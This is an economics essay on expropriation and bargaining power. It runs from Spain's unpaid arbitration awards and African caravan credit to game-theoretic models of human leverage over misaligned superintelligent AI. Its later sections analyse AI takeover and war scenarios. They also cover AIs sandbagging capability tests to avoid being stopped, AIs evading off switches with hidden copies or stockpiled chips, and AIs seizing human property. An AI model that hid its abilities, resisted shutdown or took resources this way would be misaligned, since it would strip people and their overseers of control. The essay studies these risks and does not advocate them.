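Spain has resisted paying arbitration awards to investors who sued after it changed its support for renewable energy. By late 2024 it had 24 unpaid awards worth about $1.5 billion, the most of any country, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Spain Tops the Ranking as the Most Non-compliant State*. The European Union's Court of Justice has ruled that arbitration between an EU investor and an EU member state is incompatible with EU law, so courts throughout the Union refuse to enforce such awards. Courts in Australia, Britain, Switzerland and the United States have been much more willing to enforce them. Spain made its first payment in June 2025, when it agreed to pay $32 million to the American firm Blasket, according to The Global Legal Post's *Investors using media to pressurise states into paying $83bn*.

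An award is therefore useful only in a place where the losing state has property to seize and where neither that state nor a group of states it belongs to makes the law. Venezuela had bought Citgo in the 1980s and 1990 to secure buyers for its heavy oil, which put refineries worth billions under the authority of American courts long before it seized ConocoPhillips's projects. A government planning a seizure today could first move its money and ships to countries whose courts wouldn't let the company take them. If a state kept all its property at home, or could overrule every court that might hear the case, the company could again only threaten to withhold whatever the state still needed from it.

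## Withholding future output from a stronger party: bandits and superintelligent AI

In the late nineteenth century, villagers in the interior of west central Africa had no court or treaty to protect them from the armed caravans that came for their ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. Unlike a foreign investor, who can refuse to come back after a seizure, the villagers couldn't leave, so a caravan could rob them repeatedly. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) argues that they still got many caravans to pay, by keeping little worth stealing and selling goods they had not yet gathered.

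### Trading in goods that don't exist yet

A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people and brought cloth, gin, tobacco, beads and guns from the Angolan coast. It was usually stronger than a village because the traders controlled the supply of guns, and after a raid it could escape to the coast.

Suppose a caravan can earn 4 by staying near the coast. If a village gathers a large stock of ivory, plundering it is worth 10 to the caravan after travel costs and buying it is worth 8, so the caravan plunders. If the villagers produce only what they need to live, a raid is worth just 1, so the caravan stays away. The village is then safe, but neither side gains from trade.

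Credit lets the caravan and the villagers trade without a stock of ivory. The caravan hands over its cloth and tobacco first, the villagers go out to hunt elephants, and the caravan comes back later for ivory worth 8. If δ is the caravan's discount factor for the wait, the trade is worth 8δ, which beats staying home, worth 4, if δ is above one half. A caravan that discounted the future at 15 per cent a year could wait almost five years. The German traveller Paul Pogge wrote that traders waited months and years for their debtors.

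The villagers soon used up what they had received, so the caravan couldn't take it back. They also repaid in instalments, which kept their stocks low. Leeson (2005), in *Self-enforcing arrangements in African political economy*, adds that a trader who had to return for each instalment had a reason to behave peacefully on every visit.

Cattle and people were harder to keep out of reach than ivory. If they make raiding a second village worth 6, a caravan will trade there on credit only if its δ is above 6/8. A caravan with a δ of 0.6 would trade with the first village but plunder the second. A caravan with a δ of 0.9 values the trade at 7.2, so it would pay up to 1.2 for permission to trade. Leeson interprets the tribute that village headmen demanded as such a payment, by which patient traders in effect compensated villages for impatient traders' raids. Headmen often asked for something the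 village would consume quickly, such as an ox, or for a novelty that no trader would carry back to the coast to sell, such as a watch.

### Why the caravan's force secured the debt

A lender who pays first normally risks that the borrower won't deliver, but these lenders could collect by force. A caravan of traders strong enough to rob a village could also punish it for defaulting, so the caravan could safely pay in advance. The explorer David Livingstone recorded that one trader took ten men and ten goats from a chief who could not repay a debt. A caravan also had an interest in keeping its debtors alive and stopping other caravans from robbing them.

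Villagers who default save months of hunting, but Leeson's model leaves out this gain. Its villagers always deliver, because defaulting only loses them whatever the caravan seizes. Villagers who keep stocks low to deter raids also leave little for a creditor to seize. If gathering the ivory takes effort they value at 3 and they would lose only 1 in a raid, they do better to keep the cloth and gather nothing.

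Creditors could solve this problem by seizing people, as Livingstone's trader did. The historian Spicksley writes that default could also lead to enslavement in early modern Angola. The hope of further advances presumably encouraged villagers to repay too, though Leeson's model works without repeated dealings. Peaceful trade in ivory and rubber may thus have depended partly on the threat of enslaving those who failed to deliver.

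### How good the evidence is

Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. These reports are good evidence that credit was common, repayment was slow and headmen demanded tribute. The timing also fits, because references to credit are rare in the first half of the century and common in the second, when ivory, rubber and wax were replacing slaves as the main exports. Villagers could leave rubber in the ground until a buyer had paid, but they couldn't hide themselves from slavers in the same way.

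The evidence about motives is weaker. Pogge thought people would have little interest in gathering rubber or hunting elephants without payment in advance, which could be true even if nobody feared a raid. Credit was also an old practice in the region. *A "Time of Clothes"*, Ball's history of the Angolan rubber boom, describes how coastal merchants had advanced goods to traders since the days of the slave trade. Leeson's main example of debtors being protected is a report that traders had caravans plundered after a business quarrel, which doesn't show anyone defending a village.

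Caravans may not always have been the stronger side either. According to *Angola on the Move* (Heintze and von Oppen 2008), African rulers still largely controlled passage along the long-distance trails until late in the century. A ruler who can close a road can charge a toll, so Leeson's reasoning about risk isn't needed to explain such tolls. Leeson accepts that some chiefs could extract tribute by force, but thinks their power more often came from withholding access or help, for instance by keeping the canoe on their side of a river or refusing to supply guides.

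Rubber gatherers in neighbouring Congo fared much worse. King Leopold of the Belgians and the concession companies forced Africans there to collect rubber, and most of the gatherers earned little or nothing from it. In the Angolan interior, which Europeans didn't yet rule, African-owned caravans bought rubber from the people who gathered it. Ball reports that in 1893 a pound of rubber cost a yard of cloth in the far east of what is now Angola and sold for the price of two yards on the coast. In both places the rubber was still in the forest, so raiders couldn't simply pick it up. This protected the gatherers from armed traders passing through, but not from a power that stayed and could make them work.

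### When the stronger side wants rules

The stronger side can sometimes gain from giving up its advantage. *Trade Implies Law* (Anderson and Young, 2000) studies merchants who must pay for a voyage before they can trade. Without courts, merchants are open to hold-up once they arrive, because the cost of the voyage is already sunk.

Suppose a good is worth 100 to buyers and, unsold, nothing to sellers. Travel costs differ from trader to trader, so at a price of *p*, 100 − *p* buyers find the journey worthwhile. The number of sellers who come equals the price each expects to receive. If courts enforce contracts, buyers and sellers agree on a price of 50 before they travel. If there are no courts and the sellers bargain harder, they might push the price up to 80 once the buyers have arrived.

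| | Price | Buyers | Sellers | Chance of a sale | Expected receipts per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| No courts, strong sellers | 80 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 40 |

The high price keeps buyers away and attracts too many sellers, so even the sellers would be better off with courts. Anderson and Young call this the power of the weak. They show that everyone prefers the rule of law if the difference in bargaining power is large enough, but the strong may prefer to do without it if the difference is smaller. If four times as many sellers came for the same expected receipts, the price with courts would be only 20. Sellers who could force the price up to 50 without courts would expect 25 each, so they would oppose courts.

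A monopolist lacks this reason to want courts, because it has no rivals to crowd its side of the market. It must still convince the weaker traders that it won't hold them up, or they will stay at home. Large set-up costs can help convince them, if the monopolist can recover those costs only by staying in business for many years. But the traders get worse prices than they would under the rule of law, and the monopolist has an interest in preventing courts from developing. Anderson and Young also assume that the weak are otherwise safe from theft, which the African villagers were not.

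### Four cases with a superintelligence

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans. The AI is misaligned (its goals are not the ones its designers intended) and gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal might be, for example, to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson considers four cases, each removing a protection that people had in the previous one.

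In the first case, a government can still punish theft. Let *H* be the harm people suffer if the AI takes their zinc and they do nothing, and *C* what they would have to give up to recover the zinc and punish the AI. They will punish it only if *C* is less than *H*. If *C* is less than *H* and the punishment would leave the AI worse off than buying the zinc, the AI will buy it. Small thefts can go unpunished because *H* is smaller than *C*. An AI might therefore do well by taking a little at a time, as governments do in creeping expropriation.

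In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs that are just as strong control neighbouring areas. If the local AI takes everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- *S* is what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything.
- *T* is what it gets each year if it takes only a moderate share.
- *s* is what it gets in each later year after having taken everything.
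- δ is the AI's discount factor.

A moderate share every year is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI therefore limits itself to the moderate share if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is the discounted loss of next year's income, and the right side is what the AI gains this year by taking everything. The AI never pays for the zinc, because Thompson assumes that trade is worth even less to it than *s*. People also need somewhere better to go, and although they may be able to take their skills and some machines to a rival, they can't take a mine.

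In the third case, one AI controls everything and nobody can flee. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an interest in the country's output because it can tax that output for years. If the AI strips people of everything, they have less reason to produce, so *s* is small. The condition is the same as before. With *S* = 10, *T* = 4 and *s* = 1, it becomes 9δ ≥ 6, so the AI taxes people instead of stripping them if δ is at least 2/3. At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and stripping is worth 19. At 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and stripping is worth 11.

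Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan. But with these numbers, even an AI that valued next year's zinc as much as this year's would strip people if it had more than a one in three chance each year of losing them to a rival. Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit its own taxes to encourage people to produce more. With no one to enforce the limit, people would have to judge whether keeping to it would still be in the AI's interest once they had produced the zinc.

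In the last case, the AI can take from people only once, so future taxes give it no reason for restraint. People respond as Leeson's villagers did and produce only for subsistence unless the AI pays in advance. Let *E* be the AI's payoff from trade and *I* its payoff from ignoring people and looking elsewhere. The AI pays in advance if its discount factor for the time until delivery is at least *I*/*E*. If *I* is 4 and *E* is 8, the discount factor must be at least one half, as with the caravan. A less patient AI ignores people, who remain at subsistence.

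Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is impatient. However, the last two cases make opposite assumptions about theft. In the monopolist case, the AI gains more from stealing than from trade even when people produce little. In the one-time encounter, it gains more by ignoring people who produce little, because it has better uses for its time and energy. Otherwise, the AI would rob people even at subsistence, and holding back production would not protect them.

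Thompson also writes that people are worse off in each case than in the one before. But under the model's payoffs, people who sell on credit get the full gain from trade, while the monopolist's subjects get nothing for their taxes.

### Land, food and full storehouses

All of this assumes that human output is worth buying. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that even a producer who is better at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to others. A superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc but have more valuable uses for its computing power, so it would leave zinc production to them.

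Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living. In his example of two countries that make hot dogs and buns, trade cuts the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the less productive country's from 50 to 45. But the calculation assumes that both populations go on existing, and leaves out whether the stronger side could make better use of the land and sunlight that the weaker side lives on. Cars replaced horses even though horses could still work, because their work was not always worth their feed.

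Thompson's condition for taxing leads to the same worry if *s* includes what the AI itself could earn by using people's land. In the table, *S* stays at 10 and *T* stays at 4.

| AI's yearly income after taking everything (*s*) | Lowest δ at which it taxes instead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 or more | none |

Once the land is worth at least as much to the AI as the tax, the AI's patience no longer protects people. Similarly, a host's patience no longer protects a foreign company once the host can earn more from a plant without the company than with it.

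People who withhold output must also be able to live on what they keep. The Ganguela, who gathered much of Angola's rubber, raised their own millet and cattle, so they could stop gathering rubber without going hungry. A city that depended on an AI to run its power grid and deliver its food couldn't hold out like that. The AI would know that the city's people would suffer from a stoppage before it did.

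Finally, there must be little for the AI to seize. If it can seize existing assets worth *W*, and *W* is more than it would get by ignoring people, it will trade on credit only if its discount factor is at least *W*/*E*. If *E* is 8, assets worth 6 raise the minimum discount factor from 1/2 to 3/4, and if the assets are worth 8 or more, no discount factor is high enough. A village can leave its ivory in the forest until someone pays for it, but an industrial economy can't wait for payment before building its mines, power stations and computers.

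Threatening to withhold future output won't recover assets that people have already handed over, because the AI doesn't even have to seize them. Suppose it already controls mines and factories worth 50 to it, and people threaten to produce no more zinc unless it gives them back. If trade stopped, the AI would lose at most 4, the difference between trading with people and ignoring them. The threat might get people a better price for new zinc, but it wouldn't get the mines and factories back.

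### Enslavement, and an AI that needs nothing

A strong enough AI could also force people to produce. Thompson treats enslavement as a version of the monopolist case. A patient AI that owned people's output would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract over time, and it would avoid cruelty that reduced their output. This incentive wouldn't protect people who are too old or ill to produce more than their upkeep costs. Forced labour also undermines the one-time bargain, because an AI that can make people work doesn't have to pay them in advance. Rulers in the Congo had this power over rubber gatherers.

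Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing people produce. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might harm them as a side effect of pursuing its goals, for instance by polluting. Following the economist Ronald Coase, Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, provided that agreeing on the terms and enforcing them didn't cost too much. The greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would need something to pay with, and an AI that wanted nothing from them would have no reason to accept.

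## Human leverage once AI can do without human inputs

An AI that needs nothing from people has no reason to trade with them, but people start out with things that AI needs. They own the computers it runs on and the capital for building more, and they still do most of the world's physical work. On the optimistic view, AIs will gain more by buying these things than by fighting for them, and will keep buying them for a long time.

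In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) examine when humans and AIs would avoid conflict. Under current law an AI is its owner's property, so the owner can delete it, retrain it or take anything it earns. An AI with its own goals is therefore like a foreign investor without a treaty. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

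Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. No court could enforce a contract not to attack, because a successful attack would leave nobody able to sue. But courts could enforce thousands of small deals, such as trading computing power for a new vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, 1,667 deals are worth more than the attack.

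This sum ignores the discount factor, δ. Salib and Goldstein think that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed, but a sufficiently impatient AI would attack however many deals lay ahead. An endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ from one deal to the next is above 0.9994. That corresponds to a yearly δ of about 0.80 if the two sides trade every day and about 0.97 if they trade once a week.

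Even a patient AI would attack if it expected people to attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People could force a weak AI to work for them, so granting it rights instead would show that they meant to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, setting aside those so strong that they "may simply not need anything from humans". Trade in existing goods ends once each resource belongs to whoever can make the best use of it. After that, AIs have a reason to keep trading only if they still want human work.

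### Inputs that still come only from people

Salib and Goldstein note that in 2026 people still owned all the computers and were far better than AIs at most jobs that involve handling complicated physical objects, such as folding laundry. They don't expect people's general lead in physical work to last very long, although robots' limited senses and a shortage of training data could preserve it in some jobs.

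Human work protects people until AI can do it equally well, and ownership protects them only while they can enforce it. A foreign company's title to a mine likewise depends on enforcement once the host country has learned to run the mine.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, recommends tracking both what AI can do and how much of the labour, chips and power it needs still depends on people. AI's dependence on people would end if AI could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. It may never end if new kinds of work for people keep appearing.

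### How much an AI would pay for human help

Mohseni's model treats people and AIs as two parties that divide one unit of resources. Four quantities matter:

- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without people. At 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- *x*ₕ is the share of resources that leaves people as well off as they were before AI.
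- *x̄* is the share that sustains human work, including the institutions and infrastructure behind it.
- γ is the cost that people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce.

Suppose people get a share *x* that is large enough to keep them working. The AI then uses the remaining 1 − *x* at full productivity. Without people it would have everything, but would use it at only a fraction θ of full productivity. An AI that doesn't care about people gains from the deal only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so it will give them less than 1 − θ. People gain only if they get more than *x*ₕ. Exchange alone can therefore benefit both sides only if

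θ < 1 − max(*x*ₕ, *x̄*).

Before AI, people had all the resources. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before, so *x*ₕ is 0.1. Let *x̄* be smaller, say 0.04. Trade can then be enough only while θ is below 0.9.

| AI's independence (θ) | Upper limit on people's share | Living standard at that share (before AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 5 |
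| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The AI's capability doesn't appear in the formula because a more capable AI produces more with people and without them, by the same proportion. Similarly, making the power plant in the earlier example ten times as large would not change the proportions: the host could still earn 6 of every 10 alone, so θ would still be 0.6 and the company could still get at most 4.

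What people get depends on bargaining power. If the AI could dictate the terms, and a breakdown in relations would hurt people, it would give them only the 0.04 that keeps them working, or the equivalent of what they could keep without a deal if that was more. They could end up with two-fifths of their old living standard even if the AI could produce nothing without them. A government that wants a foreign company's mine to keep producing has to leave the company a similar minimum.

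The model compares any deal with the worst case for people, a world in which the AI has all the resources, including everything people own today. Owning resources therefore gives people no leverage unless they can make the AI worse off for ignoring their ownership.

### Making it costly to ignore people

A fully independent AI loses whatever resources it leaves to people, so it will leave them a share only if it would lose more from a breakdown. When θ is 1, this means γ must exceed *x*ₕ, which is 0.1 in the example. If the AI still needs people a little, that need adds to their leverage, and 1 − θ + γ must be greater than *x*ₕ. At a θ of 0.95, a γ just above 0.05 can be enough. Mohseni doesn't count a peace that rests only on γ as mutual benefit, since the AI would do better if there were no people.

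Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that θ rises and γ falls as AI becomes more capable. γ falls if the damage people can do grows more slowly than the AI's output. Suppose they can destroy computers worth 100 to the AI. If the AI could produce 500 in all, γ is 100/500, or 0.2. If it could produce 2,000, γ is only 0.05. American aid sanctions had a similar weakness, because a government that seized more property didn't lose more aid.

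Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to keep the AI's loss high. One is a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would hurt AIs badly but people only modestly, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware. An unreliable off switch would also help. If it had a one in five chance of working, and the AI would lose everything if it did, the expected value of γ would be 0.2. But either measure would threaten an AI less if it had stored enough chips, or hidden copies of itself.

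When both kinds of leverage are too small, people can keep their old living standard only if the AI cares about them. Let α be the weight the AI gives to human welfare and 1 − α the weight it gives to its own goal. Leaving people a tenth of all resources reduces what the AI can produce by a tenth and gives people their former standard of living, which counts as 0.63 on Mohseni's scale. With θ at 1, α must be at least 0.61 if the AI could produce 10 with all the resources, and at least 0.94 if it could produce 100. The exact figures depend on the units, but α has to approach 1 if the AI always has a use for more resources and its productivity with them grows faster than people's. If human productivity grew as fast as the AI's, the required α would stop rising.

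Competition between AIs could also wear this care away. An AI that leaves people a tenth of its resources grows more slowly than a selfish one that keeps everything, unless monitors catch and punish the selfish one. If they catch half of the selfish AIs, the penalty has to exceed a fifth of their resources to outweigh the advantage of keeping everything. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, monitoring weakens as selfish AIs spread. Suppose monitors catch half while selfish AIs are rare, and the penalty is two-fifths. Selfish AIs then die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half.

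### Halting AI while people still can

People might stop the development of more independent AI while they still can. Suppose people and AI now produce 100 together, and people get 60. Further development would raise output to 1,000, but the AI would no longer need people and would leave them only 20. People are therefore better off halting development and keeping their 60. Both sides would gain if development went ahead and people got 200, but the AI can't credibly promise to give them that amount once it no longer needs them.

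When people wastefully halt AI development because they can't rely on getting a share of the gains later, the loss is the same as when a company never builds a mine because it expects the government to seize it. Mohseni shows that people would never halt development wastefully if the AI could commit in advance to how the gains will be divided. But whatever enforces that commitment has to hold against an AI that may learn to get around it. The terms also reflect each side's power when they agree, so an enforcement mechanism built late will protect people less.

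A foreign company has to demand arbitration before it builds a mine, because a government that already has the mine gains nothing by agreeing to it. People would likewise have to secure protections before AI can do without their inputs. Arbitration relies on foreign courts that the government doesn't control, but once people have lost their leverage, the enforcer would have to be another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself. People's safety would then depend on how the other AI treated them or how well the constraint protected them.

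People also need to know when to stop an AI. If they stop every AI that tests as highly capable, a highly capable AI has a reason to do badly on the tests. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI, and evaluators detect hidden abilities 30 per cent of the time. The AI will hide its abilities if the downside of doing so is less than 7. Mohseni finds that aligned AIs would also hide theirs if they valued continuing, so concealment wouldn't prove bad intentions. This result requires highly capable AIs to be rare enough that people let an AI continue when tests don't reveal high capability. A host government has a similar reason to hide how well its engineers could run a mine until the company has finished building it.

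### Suppliers who can replace one another

An AI may depend heavily on human work without depending on any particular group of people. Suppose any of ten countries could provide help that is worth 50 to the AI. A country that asks for 20 loses the work to one that asks for 15, and the bidding continues until the winner is no better off than it would be without a deal. Mohseni proves that this happens however much the AI needs the help.

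Foreign investors have the same problem when a rival can replace them, as happened with Thailand's toll road. Suppliers can keep their leverage only by acting together, as OPEC's members tried to do with oil, or by controlling something nobody else can provide.

Competition between AIs for human help would benefit people, but it could raise the human share only to 1 − θ, because at that share the winning bidder does no better than the losers. As θ approaches 1, the bids fall toward zero however many AIs take part.

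Control over AI chips is an obvious source of leverage, but only for those who have it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group controls what the AI depends on. That group stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost fully independent, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. For the rest of the population to stay better off, the AI must be highly aligned much earlier, unless the small group shares. Mohseni compares this with how states that depend little on taxing their citizens tend to be less accountable to them.

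### Fighting before the balance shifts

People who expect to lose leverage might also use force while they are still strong. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell's account of war between states to AI. War destroys resources, so there is always some division that both sides would prefer to fighting. But if one side is growing stronger, it can't credibly promise to respect that division later, and the declining side may do better to attack at once.

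Suppose people and an AI divide 100 in each of two rounds, and a war would destroy a fifth of whatever is still to be divided. People have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war in the first round but only a 10 per cent chance in the second. Whoever wins a war in the first round keeps what is left in both rounds, so people can expect 0.7 × 160 = 112 from fighting then. If they wait, the AI needs to give them only 8 in the second round, because they could expect only 0.1 × 80 = 8 from fighting at that point. Even if the AI gave them all 100 in the first round, they would get 108 from peace, which is less than they could expect from fighting at the start.

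So they fight, although splitting both rounds 60 to 40 would give people 120 and the AI 80, compared with 112 and 48 from war. If people's chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, peace could give them up to 132, so the two sides could avoid war. Goldstein reports Fearon's argument that gradual shifts in power may leave room for bargaining. AI could shift power suddenly, because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers use more data and computing power, and because AIs might speed up their own improvement.

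The rising side may foresee an attack and strike first. Some concessions also shift the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, as do people who let an AI improve itself, so Goldstein expects compromise on these points to be unusually hard. Goldstein analyzes AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans. An AI far stronger than people would risk little by fighting them, and people would have little chance of stopping it.

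Foreign companies rarely have armies, but they too may act before their position weakens, as Kennecott did when it stopped putting more of its own money at risk in Chile.

### Bonds and early agreements

The side that is gaining power could post a bond. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this idea for the United States and rival states that fear American AI. An independent third party would hold American assets in escrow, and the United States would lose them if it used AI to threaten another country's survival. A nonrefundable payment would not reassure rivals, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack and would pay just as willingly.

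An escrow has to last as long as the promise it secures. If the United States got its assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and break its promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips, which could stay in another country indefinitely while Americans used them remotely. A government strong enough to break its promise might also be strong enough to take the assets back by force, unless the holder destroyed them immediately.

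The size of the bond is harder to settle, because an amount that looks huge today might be trivial to a country made rich by AI. If an AI posted a bond worth a fifth of what it could produce and then grew tenfold, the bond would be worth a fiftieth of what it could produce. In Mohseni's terms, γ would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, well below the 0.1 that people need in the example. Patell and Guest suggest bonds that grow with the economy, or assets that stay scarce, such as prized historical artefacts. But a promise to keep adding to the bond also needs enforcing, and an AI might not value artefacts, though it would value chips until it could make its own. Even a large asset within foreigners' reach may not be enough, since Venezuela seized the oil projects while it owned Citgo.

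An agreement with one AI might not bind its successor, just as Allende's government didn't feel bound by Frei's contracts with the copper companies. Patell and Guest consider AIs that would refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same commitment. They think this would be extremely difficult to achieve, and it could also stop people from correcting an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

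Uncertainty about who will end up stronger can make an early agreement attractive. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example of two great powers with equal chances of dominating the world once AI can match people at most tasks. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power values every tenfold increase equally, so that going from 10 to 100 units is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000, then each values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would much prefer 5,000 each. An even split appeals to both sides as long as neither has more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning, but once the winner is known, it has no reason to share.

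This works less well for an AI that values every unit of resources equally, as the AI does in Mohseni's model. Such an AI would value the even gamble at 5,000.5, slightly more than the split offers. It would agree only if the struggle itself would cause it losses, or if it had a less than even chance of winning.

Enforcement remains a problem even if both sides want the deal at first. Forethought points out that a party will want to break it as soon as it is confident of taking nearly everything. Short agreements renewed in stages don't solve this, because each renewal reflects the new balance of power. Private parties also can't put a future windfall in escrow before they own it. Two great powers might instead grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by breaking the deal once, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to punish violations. Forethought is unsure whether this would work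 but more hopeful than not.

People would struggle to grow in step with AIs that improve much faster than they do. A jointly built enforcer looks more useful to them, provided they design and check it while they still understand how it works. Its reliability would then matter more than any bond.

### Which resource is scarce

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle behind Thompson's zinc trade. Salib and Goldstein develop his argument by asking which resource limits the AI. Suppose an AI could spend a day repairing computers, using computing time worth 100 to it, or hire a person to do the job for food and energy worth 10. It gains 90 by hiring the person. As the AI's other work becomes more valuable, it gains more by handing over such chores.

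This depends on people not using up the resource the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. If the energy that supports the worker could instead provide computing worth 150, the AI is better off making the repairs itself and keeping the energy. Mohseni notes that Smith recognised this exception: if energy can be turned into computing, starving people to make more AI could be advantageous. Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might help to build fusion reactors, after which chips could be the scarce resource again.

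Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage can give people something to sell, which means θ is below 1. But for people to live as well as before, their help must be worth more than the share of resources they need. At a θ of 0.97, the AI would still gain from hiring people, but it would give them less than 3 per cent of resources when they need 10 per cent.

Governments could try to keep people useful. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to improve at certain tasks where people are still better, which resembles a foreign company's refusal to train local engineers. People would then lose the benefit of having AI do that work. The policy would also need the support of every country that could train such an AI. Otherwise, one country's AI could learn the work that the others had reserved for people.

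### An AI that could leave people alone

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Similarly, a government that can get all its copper from its own mines may not bother to seize a small foreign one. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. Their partnership with the AI would end, but they would be no worse off than before AI.

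An AI that seeks more resources could make people poorer without attacking them. If it can pay more for land, energy and materials than people can, they will have to live on less. Laws might prevent this, and AIs might uphold human property rights to protect their own, but people would then depend on these protections rather than on the value of their work.

Partnerships in nature don't offer much reassurance either. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have lasted because their hosts need them. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. Domestic animals survive partly because people control their breeding, but hardly anyone hoping for a partnership with AI means an arrangement like that.

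Barnett also argues that people who want only a comfortable life would need few resources, so an AI with limited goals would have little reason to hurt them. Mohseni accepts this for people who care only about consumption. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and correction threatens its goals even if they consume very little. Suppose people give control a weight of 0.2 in their welfare, and full control would let them correct the AI with a probability of 0.3. An AI that could dictate terms and was otherwise sure of reaching its goal would leave them full control only if α was at least 0.6. If better oversight raised the probability of correction to 0.8, α would have to be at least 0.8.

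## Whether AIs would respect human property to protect their own

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, expects that once robots are vastly more capable than people, people will be like retirees, who no longer sell their work but can live on what they own as long as the law protects it. Someone choosing a country to retire in would look for low prices and little crime, and wouldn't much care what the locals valued. By the same reasoning, people should worry less about whether robots share their values than about whether robots respect a law that protects everyone's property. Hanson thinks that if robots used the same law among themselves as with people, people's "retirement income" could buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

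Hanson gives little reason why robots that could easily rob people would obey such a law. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, has since argued in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that AIs with property of their own would leave human property alone, because taking it would make every other owner less secure. Salib and Goldstein assume that AIs will want to buy human work, but Assadi's argument also covers people who only collect rents and dividends.

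### Why nobody seizes Alaska

Excluding federal property, Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, so seizing it would yield about $3,000 for each person in the other 49 states. Those states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Some Americans would object out of sympathy, but Assadi thinks the main obstacle is that everyone else would wonder whether their property would be taken next. Owners would work and invest less, so there would be less to buy even for people who kept everything they had.

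On this view, secure property is a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because they expect others to do the same, and it doesn't depend on an instinct that AIs might lack. Hunter-gatherers typically make a successful hunter share the kill, and they ridicule, shun or even murder one who refuses.

A short calculation shows how little fear might be enough. Suppose people own a fraction *h* of all property and AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it in proportion to what they already have, each AI's income from property rises by *h*/(1 − *h*). But the seizure also gives each AI a chance *q* of losing everything in any later year. With a discount factor of δ, the AI ends up worse off if

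*q* > [(1 − δ)/δ] × [*h*/(1 − *h*)].

The table uses a δ of 0.95.

| Human share of property | Rise in each AI's income | Yearly risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 25% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.05% |

Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, by earning higher wages and investing them, so the lower rows matter most. The calculation also leaves out the cost of fighting people and any fall in output, both of which would make a seizure less attractive. But if AIs were certain that only people's property would be seized, *q* would be zero, and even 1 per cent of the world's property would be worth taking.

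### Output under War Communism

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism. Under this policy, between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and tried to eliminate private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 discussion with Daniel Filan on his AI safety podcast AXRP, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

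*Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison 2011) reconstructs Russia's national income for these years. The table gives its figures for the territory the Soviet state held between the world wars.

| Million roubles at 1913 prices | 1913 | 1917 | 1921 | Change, 1917–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 2,408 | 1,764 | 384 | −78% |
| Small-scale industry | 981 | 769 | 481 | −37% |
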